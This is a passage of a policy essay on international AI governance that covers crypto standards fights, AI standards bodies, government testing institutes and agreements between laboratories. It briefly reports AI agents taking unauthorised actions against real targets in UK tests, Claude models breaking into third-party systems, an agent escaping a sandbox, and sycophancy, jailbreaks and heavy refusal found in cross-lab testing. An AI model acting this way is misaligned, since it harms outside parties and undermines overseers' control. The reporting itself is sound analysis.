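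People deployed the IETF's encryption standards. In the RFC Editor's *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*, Stephen Farrell wrote that the web was largely unencrypted in 2013 and described a long effort to change that, in which Let's Encrypt, a free certificate service begun outside the IETF, played a large part. More than 90 percent of email between mail servers is now encrypted in transit. In the same collection, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that the NSA had become any less aggressive and noted that nobody had restricted its legal powers.

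The agency kept its aims, but reading traffic in bulk became harder and more expensive. That constraint has survived three changes of president because it is built into software all over the world, which no executive order can revoke.

The IETF is arguing about the NSA's influence again. A draft would let the protocol that secures web traffic use ML-KEM, which is designed to resist quantum computers, without an older method alongside it. Opponents want both, so that a flaw in ML-KEM doesn't expose everything, and some see the NSA's purchasing power behind the draft. Daniel Bernstein, who co-wrote the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, appealed the working group's decision to take it up. A reviewer for the IETF (2025) agreed with the chairs that there had been rough consensus. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, defends the draft as a stable description for people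 who choose that option. The draft would not become a standard, and the registry entry would mark the option as not recommended.

That is a fair reply about the text, but a large buyer may need only a stable description of the option to write it into its own contracts. The first attempt to finish the draft ended in December 2025 without consensus. On 19 July 2026 a chair declared rough consensus, and the IETF-wide comment period opened at the end of that month.

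### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small, cheap devices, and in 2014 it proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard on lightweight cryptography. NSA employees became the project's editors. Experts from other countries asked for the reasoning behind the design, especially the number of scrambling rounds, which determines the safety margin. iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, citing emails seen by Reuters, reported that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared the agency was promoting the ciphers because it could break them.

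The NSA gave ground. It withdrew every version that handled data in blocks smaller than 128 bits, and it published a design paper in 2017. But the paper mostly cited other people's analysis, and its editors would not say whether the agency knew of attacks that academics had not found. National bodies voted three times on successive drafts:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
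| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Autumn 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Two-thirds was the minimum, and opponents could still argue after the second ballot that there was no consensus. In Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project to standardize the two NSA ciphers, four voted to continue it, and four abstained. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that the ciphers had back doors. The committee cancelled the project because it lacked enough information to trust the ciphers, without claiming that they had back doors. Dual_EC_DRBG would have failed the same standard in 2005.

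Seven months later, ISO published Simon and Speck in two standards for radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in a warehouse. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* welcomed the result and pointed to military uses in supply chains. The second edition of the Simon tag standard, published in March (ISO/IEC, 2026), offers blocks of 64 and 96 bits, sizes that the agency had given up in the cryptography committee. There is a technical case for smaller blocks because radio tags have very little circuitry. Still, the NSA got an international standard for its ciphers through a different subcommittee, whose members hadn't spent three years arguing about them.

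The 2018 refusal helped change Google's plan to encrypt cheap Android phones with Speck. That summer, amid the controversy, Google dropped the cipher and designed a replacement, partly because of the Linux community's criticism of its engineers.

### China's wireless standard

China tried the opposite order, with the law first and the international standard afterwards. In 2003 it announced that all wireless networking equipment sold there must use WAPI, a Chinese security standard. The encryption algorithm was secret, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of the few Chinese companies that held it. Intel said it would stop selling its wireless chips in China, and three members of President Bush's cabinet wrote to Beijing. In April 2004 China suspended the requirement indefinitely.

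China then submitted WAPI to ISO/IEC, where national bodies voted it down in 2006 and adopted a rival standard from an American-based engineering association. Chinese regulators still promoted WAPI. From about 2009, they approved Wi-Fi phones if they also supported WAPI, and Apple sold an iPhone in China that supported both.

The two losses are awkward to compare, since China was imposing a rule and the United States only wanted approval. Neither state accepted the vote as final. The winners could put more pressure on China, because American officials and companies could threaten its supply of chips, while the countries that stopped Simon and Speck had only their votes to use against the NSA.

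### AI standards in late 2026

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work on AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, run internal audits and correct the problems they find. An annex lists controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it explains why. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, more than a year after it had published its own policy on dangerous capabilities. By the previous section's test of depth, the standard probably required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. An auditor checks whether the company has a process and follows it, so a company can hold a valid certificate and still release a dangerous model.

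The European standards are later and closer to law. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline by a long way. In *What happened*, Smith blames the complexity of the task, the effort of reaching consensus in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that existing international work didn't cover. The European Ombudsman has also received complaints about the committee's transparency and mix of experts.

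In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on delayed standards if the public enquiry went well, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, but it removed the stage at which national bodies can reject a finished text. The first main result, EN 18286 on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only once the Commission cites it, and the EU has meanwhile postponed parts of the Act that these standards support.

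The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes the committee's work as support for the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU handles general-purpose models, including frontier models, mainly through a separate code of practice. So the standards with the clearest route to legal force mostly do not apply to the companies that build the most capable models.

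NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Both are voluntary, and a new administration can rewrite them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework.

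None of these documents sets a threshold for dangerous capability, such as how much help with making a pathogen is too much or what test result should stop a release. Laboratories and testing institutes still disagree about how to measure such things, and a threshold that binds would cost some committee members money. Standards also take too long to write. ISO/IEC cancels projects that have not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one extension of up to a year, and frontier laboratories replace their models several times in that period.

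### Why Washington stays

The cynical explanation is that the United States stays in standards bodies because it expects to write the standards, and there is plenty of evidence for this. An American comment replaced an ISO draft in 2003. ANSI runs the secretariat of the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The secretariat has to set aside its national position, but it prepares the agendas, minutes and drafts. American officials also talk openly about spreading American standards along with American AI. If this explanation is right, the United States would stop participating once it started to lose.

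The United States has stayed in technical standards bodies even after losing disputes there. American delegates kept working in the same ISO/IEC committee after their defeat in 2018, and American engineers helped write the protocols that made the NSA's job harder. Companies supply most of the American experts, and they want products that work abroad whatever the government thinks about global governance. The American member of ISO is ANSI, which isn't a government agency, so a president can't withdraw from ISO just by signing an order. When President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations in January 2026, ISO wasn't on the list.

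The second account explains more of the record, but the United States has lost little in its defeats so far. After one committee rejected Simon and Speck, another accepted them, and no standards body has yet tried to impose a standard that American AI companies badly wanted to avoid. Until one does, nobody can tell whether the United States remains in these bodies because it is committed to the process or because it has lost so little by taking part.

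### Standards against profit

A voluntary standard does little to restrain a firm that makes money by ignoring it. RSA Security kept Dual_EC_DRBG as its default for six years after the public warning. Farrell, looking back on the IETF's decade of work, observed that engineers had been much less angry about their own employers' collection of personal data than about the NSA's. He considers many advertising schemes pervasive monitoring in the same sense, but the IETF hasn't treated them that way.

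Many website owners adopted the web encryption standard, despite the time and money it took, because a powerful company penalized sites that did not. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser began to label every unencrypted page "not secure", a label that businesses did not want customers to see. Google had little to lose, because encryption hides a visitor's traffic from the internet provider but not from Google's own services on the page.

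A capability threshold for AI would need a similar gatekeeper, able to refuse to carry a model that failed. The large cloud providers are the obvious candidates because they run the models for most business customers. But they have a financial interest in the models they would be judging. Google builds its own frontier models, Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic.

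## Government testing institutes and their network

A testing institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. It has to ask developers for access and usually cannot penalize them for refusing, whereas a regulator can demand documents, impose a fine or keep a product off the market. The institute reports its results to the developer and to its own government, and publishes some of them. Auditors hired by developers do similar work.

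Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the science ministry. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to NIST. The European Union's AI Office works with the institutes but is also a regulator, enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### From San Francisco to Seoul

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. A year later, in San Francisco, they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member.

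The British and American institutes and their network then dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to work on security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. In December CAISI hosted the network in San Diego, and the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

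UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement and five open questions that the network's members published in February 2026. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it, describe it well enough for others to repeat, and report how uncertain the result is. NIST's account of the same document, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), was more political. It lists CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. NIST published it a week before Kratsios rejected global governance in Delhi.

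The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, for outside organisations that test models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics covered: choosing benchmarks that fit the purpose, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting a model's best performance, and keeping proper logs. None of these concerns what result should stop a release. The guidance builds on a NIST document, so CAISI had the same advantage that a country gets in ISO by supplying the first draft.

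### Testing together

The members have also run joint tests, mainly to learn whether different teams get the same results. Before the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, sticking to a given text, and several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

Another exercise tested whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists six other participants, not including the United States. The teams put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered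 privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. People and an AI model both graded the answers and sometimes disagreed, so some of the apparent difference between languages may have come from the grading.

An exercise on AI agents followed in 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The published list of participants again did not include the United States. CAISI has given the network a meeting place and a good deal of written material on methods, but other governments have done the joint testing since the first exercise. Most of that testing used open-weight models, so it needed little from American companies.

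### Saved or emptied?

The new name may have saved the network. Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety, and his administration could easily have left a group with "safety" in its name. Instead, CAISI hosted the meeting at which the word was dropped, and the United States was still a member in July 2026, after a year in which it had refused almost every other international arrangement on AI.

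The case that the change took the substance out of the network's work rests on what its members now discuss. In February, one open question was whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to real harm. The papers members had written by the Seoul meeting addressed three other questions. Singapore's covered how to test whole AI systems, Canada's what evaluators should disclose, and France's what to do first when money and time are short. The papers are useful, but a tester can follow all three without asking whether a model is dangerous.

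The second view overestimates what the network had before the name change. Its first joint exercise, under the old name, was also about testing methods, and the United States was already absent from the multilingual exercise. The new name probably helped to keep CAISI involved. The network has had no right to test unreleased models under either name. That access has always depended on separate agreements between companies and individual governments.

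### What CAISI can see

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024. By that May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. That count doesn't show how often a company changed something as a result. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do instead of how reliably it refuses. Some of the testing takes place in classified facilities.

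The older agreements have survived a change of government, though on new terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. An institute that depends so closely on a minister can change direction quickly. The article also reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had lost the job of CAISI director after four days.

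### The rulebook that nobody outside can read

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order forbids agencies to require a licence or advance clearance.

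The White House finished the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Leading AI companies agreed to it at a meeting the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of the contents, citing people familiar with it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it defines neither phrase clearly. It appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. While officials review a model, the company's own employees may have only limited access to it.

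On 9 September, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the White House framework for testing AI models. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and leave Congress to legislate without seeing it. The White House had still not released it a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

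There is a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, because a developer who knows them can train a model to pass, and a list of worrying capabilities could help an attacker. The case for hiding the rules is weaker, because the companies with the strongest motive to game the process have already seen the framework, and the people who might notice them doing so have not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't take money from the developers, check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to the models.

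### Whether a test has changed a release

Tests by the institutes have led companies to change their products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Anthropic reported that month that work with the American and British testers had led it to restructure one of its safeguard systems. Both companies had good reasons of their own to fix the problems, so the testing constrained them only slightly.

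Releases that a test delayed are harder to find, and the best candidates date from June 2026. Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after announcing them because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved.

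Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request to OpenAI came from two White House offices. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Testing therefore mattered as a step to complete, but neither account attributes the restrictions to a CAISI result. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff may have played a role that outsiders can't see. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of publicly available models.

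All this makes the word "voluntary" less reassuring. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but it complied two weeks after Commerce had effectively banned its main rival's models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the administration also took over from the laboratories the job of choosing early users. This is the strongest constraint yet to involve testing, and it came from Washington's power over its own companies.

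British tests have produced more public evidence about American models but have had less visible effect on those models. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. Its *Incident Report* disclosed a week later that in 10 of those runs an agent acted without authorisation against real people or organisations on the internet. Nolan reported that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the results don't show how the models behave in ordinary use.

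In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Other companies' models showed similar problems. The incident led AISI to tighten its own network controls and monitoring, but there is no public sign that it held back either model.

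### Britain loses access for a month

In early September Anthropic left AISI out of the tests on its next model, Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The decision came a month after an embarrassing report, which raised the suspicion that the two were connected. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that Anthropic had given no reason and had not linked the decision to the July findings.

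On 24 September it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and explained, "Because they're American companies". The request is a better explanation than revenge by Anthropic, because OpenAI, whose model had caused far less trouble in July, received it too.

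The administration reversed itself within weeks and again allowed American developers to share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 12 October 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

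This was the hardest test any institute has faced, and British access survived only because Washington changed its mind. A single request had interrupted an arrangement dating from AISI's early days. Britain's role as network coordinator gave it no right of appeal, and the companies did not publicly resist.

### Americans in the League's health work

Health officials have had to cooperate without formal US membership before. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and with it membership of the League of Nations, in 1919 and again in 1920. Americans were nonetheless prominent from the start in the League's health organisation, which was led by the Polish bacteriologist Ludwik Rajchman. The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, and Alice Hamilton, a pioneer of industrial medicine, sat on its Health Committee. Edgar Sydenstricker, a statistician from the US Public Health Service, helped to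 set up its system for tracking epidemics.

The Rockefeller Foundation, a private American charity, began paying for part of the work in 1922 and in some years supplied roughly a third of the budget. It funded the epidemic reports and a programme in which health officials toured one another's countries. It also helped open a bureau in Singapore in 1925, which collected reports of plague, cholera and smallpox from Asian ports and sent them out by telegraph and radio, so that ports could prepare before infected ships arrived.

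At the same time, the US government blocked the League's attempt to absorb an older health office in Paris, to which the United States belonged. Europe had two rival international health bodies for the next two decades.

American participation lasted through four presidents and a change of party in 1933. It weakened in the 1930s as the League lost authority, and war ended most of what remained, including the Singapore bureau when Japan took the city in 1942. The arrangement required little of the United States, which gained early warning of epidemics and gave up no freedom of action, while a foundation covered much of the cost. The case is good evidence that shared measurement and warning can work without membership, but it provides no evidence that they lead to limits.

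### Flu strains after the WHO

The United States left the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026, a year after Trump ordered the withdrawal. This put at risk the international system for updating flu vaccines. National laboratories in more than 100 countries collect flu samples and send selected viruses to a few collaborating centres, which compare them with existing vaccines. Experts meet under the WHO every February to recommend strains for the next northern winter, and every September for the next southern winter. National regulators then make their own decisions about strains, and manufacturers need about six months to produce the doses. Two of the collaborating centres are American, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis.

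In late January 2025 the administration cut off contact with the WHO on principle, ordering CDC staff to stop communicating with it. Flu work resumed a month later, when CDC scientists took part by video link in the London meeting on flu strains. Around the same time the US Food and Drug Administration cancelled a March meeting of its outside advisers, and in March it chose strains that matched the WHO's.

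All of that happened during the year of notice, while the United States was legally a member. On the day the withdrawal took effect, American officials were still discussing whether to join that February's meeting, so the earlier record isn't proof that cooperation continued on the same terms afterwards.

Some flu data doesn't depend on WHO membership, because laboratories share the viruses' genetic sequences through GISAID, a database that the WHO doesn't run. Physical samples are more vulnerable, because laboratories exchange them through the WHO's system, and sequences can't fully replace tests on live virus. Under a 2011 framework for pandemic flu, vaccine makers promised to set aside part of their production in a pandemic in return for access to viruses. The WHO signed these contracts directly with the companies, so a government's departure doesn't cancel them.

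The United States also has more reason to take part in the flu network than in the AI one. A new strain may appear first in Asia, and American manufacturers need that virus, or a close relative, to make a vaccine that works at home. CAISI can test American models without foreign help. Other governments can offer skilled testers and a second opinion, which Washington may value, but nothing it needs as much as flu samples.

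## Agreements between AI laboratories

Government testers depend on access that a developer can withhold and Washington can interrupt, as Britain found in September. Laboratories control their own models, so they can give one another access without waiting for a government. They are also the first to know what their next models can do.

People use "agreement between laboratories" for four different things. In parallel promises, several companies make the same pledge to a government but owe each other nothing. Under an information-sharing arrangement, companies tell each other about attacks, flaws or worrying behaviour they have found. In mutual testing, each company lets a rival examine its models. An agreed limit on development commits each company to hold back as long as the others do. Laboratories have done the first three. By early December 2026 they had proposed limits on development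 but had not agreed on any.

### Promises to a government

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them.

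Taken literally, that limits development. But each company wrote its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and a breach carried no penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one days before the summit. The commitments probably had more effect on companies that had no framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived, and xAI released a draft. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025, which left eight signatories without one.

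The promises then softened as competition grew. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to remove the promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping unilaterally wouldn't help anyone. Neither company had to break the Seoul text to do this, because it left the details to them.

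The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026, is another set of parallel promises. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

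1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from getting into outside computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
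4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The clause on outside systems was clearly a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into third parties' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. An internal team like the one in the second layer can give such warnings but can't make executives act on them, which is presumably why the accord adds an auditor and a board committee.

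Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty or penalty. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed at Seoul and run the data centres that other companies' models depend on. No foreign developer signed either.

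The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the six companies agreed with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

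The accord's effect depends on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with outside evaluators when the deadlines came out, so having one by December 31 requires little change from them. Meta and SpaceX may have more to change, so their compliance in January is more worth watching. The government calls the accord voluntary, but in June it got OpenAI to restrict a model by asking, so companies may feel obliged to comply with the task force's requests.

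### What rivals tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on safety testing and helps pay for outside research. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities specific to frontier AI.

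Outsiders cannot easily judge how useful that agreement is, because members share information in confidence. In the clearest public example, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models by collecting large numbers of answers from them. All three already wanted to stop the copying, and none lost anything by warning the others. A laboratory has much more to lose by telling its rivals about an embarrassing failure in its own model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed such failures publicly, which suggests that some of this information would come out without a forum.

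Information sharing also fits the coordination game better than the prisoner's dilemma. A Forum member that uses its rivals' warnings and offers none soon gets a reputation for it, and the Forum can exclude it, whereas nobody can keep a reckless developer out of the market.

### Two rivals swap models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and agreed to publish the results, which came out on 27 August. Each company loosened some of its outer safeguards so that the other could test the model itself. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

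Anthropic's researchers found that o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's specialised reasoning models, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. In simulated conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped much more readily with plainly harmful requests, including some about drug synthesis and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them when it shouldn't have.

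OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat easier than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreak with prompts designed to get round safety training. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more questions and got more of them wrong. Anthropic had put more weight on avoiding errors and OpenAI on giving answers, a difference that a company could easily miss if it tested only its own models against its own preferences.

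Still, the exercise did little to constrain either company. All the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the results appeared, so no finding could delay a release. Researchers at both companies said they wanted to do more of this testing, but neither company promised a regular schedule. The arrangement survived a commercial dispute at the beginning of August, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic made an exception for safety testing.

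It is awkward for rival laboratories to inspect each other because each would like to see the other's unreleased work. Outside assessors avoid this problem. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR employees had received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

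METR now works inside both companies and could in principle tell each whether the other is keeping a promise, without revealing how the other builds its models. It would first need a promise to check and both companies' permission to report on it.

Researchers also cooperate less formally across companies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make an undesirable trait more common, and its co-authors include one researcher from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. They published it as a shared method, which neither company is obliged to use.

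### The call to pace the frontier

OpenAI had expected to need stronger cooperation. In April 2026, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the company would at times have to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". In early September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI would soon be able to improve itself without human help, and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026)).

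In an essay of 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to improve the most capable models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI then disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic still released new models that month.

By its own account, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models once that month, after an agent escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment), and did so "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports this as part of OpenAI's argument that shared rules should protect cautious laboratories from falling behind. The pause shows that a laboratory will sometimes stop on its own after a frightening accident, but it is little evidence of whether one would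 stop because of a measurement, before any accident.

### A yardstick for limits

An agreement to slow AI development needs a way to measure its speed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, proposed one and gave OpenAI's own figures. Laboratories build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as its developers want. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

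Suppose a model predicts a text of N pieces and gives the pieces that actually came next probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model typically gives the right piece a probability of one in four, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower loss and perplexity. If it typically gives the right piece a probability of one in three, the loss is about 1.10 and the perplexity is 3.

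Perplexity is attractive because it has remained a meaningful measure while other tests have become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are increasingly difficult to measure. One METR staff member, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was unsure that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but preferred it to counting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computers more efficiently.

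On 30 November Altman and Brockman built on it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before it crossed each one. They proposed that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that the post doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

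Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also published Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan praised perplexity as a research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a cap on it would push laboratories to get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also warned that laboratories could use the time under a cap to find better ways of training.

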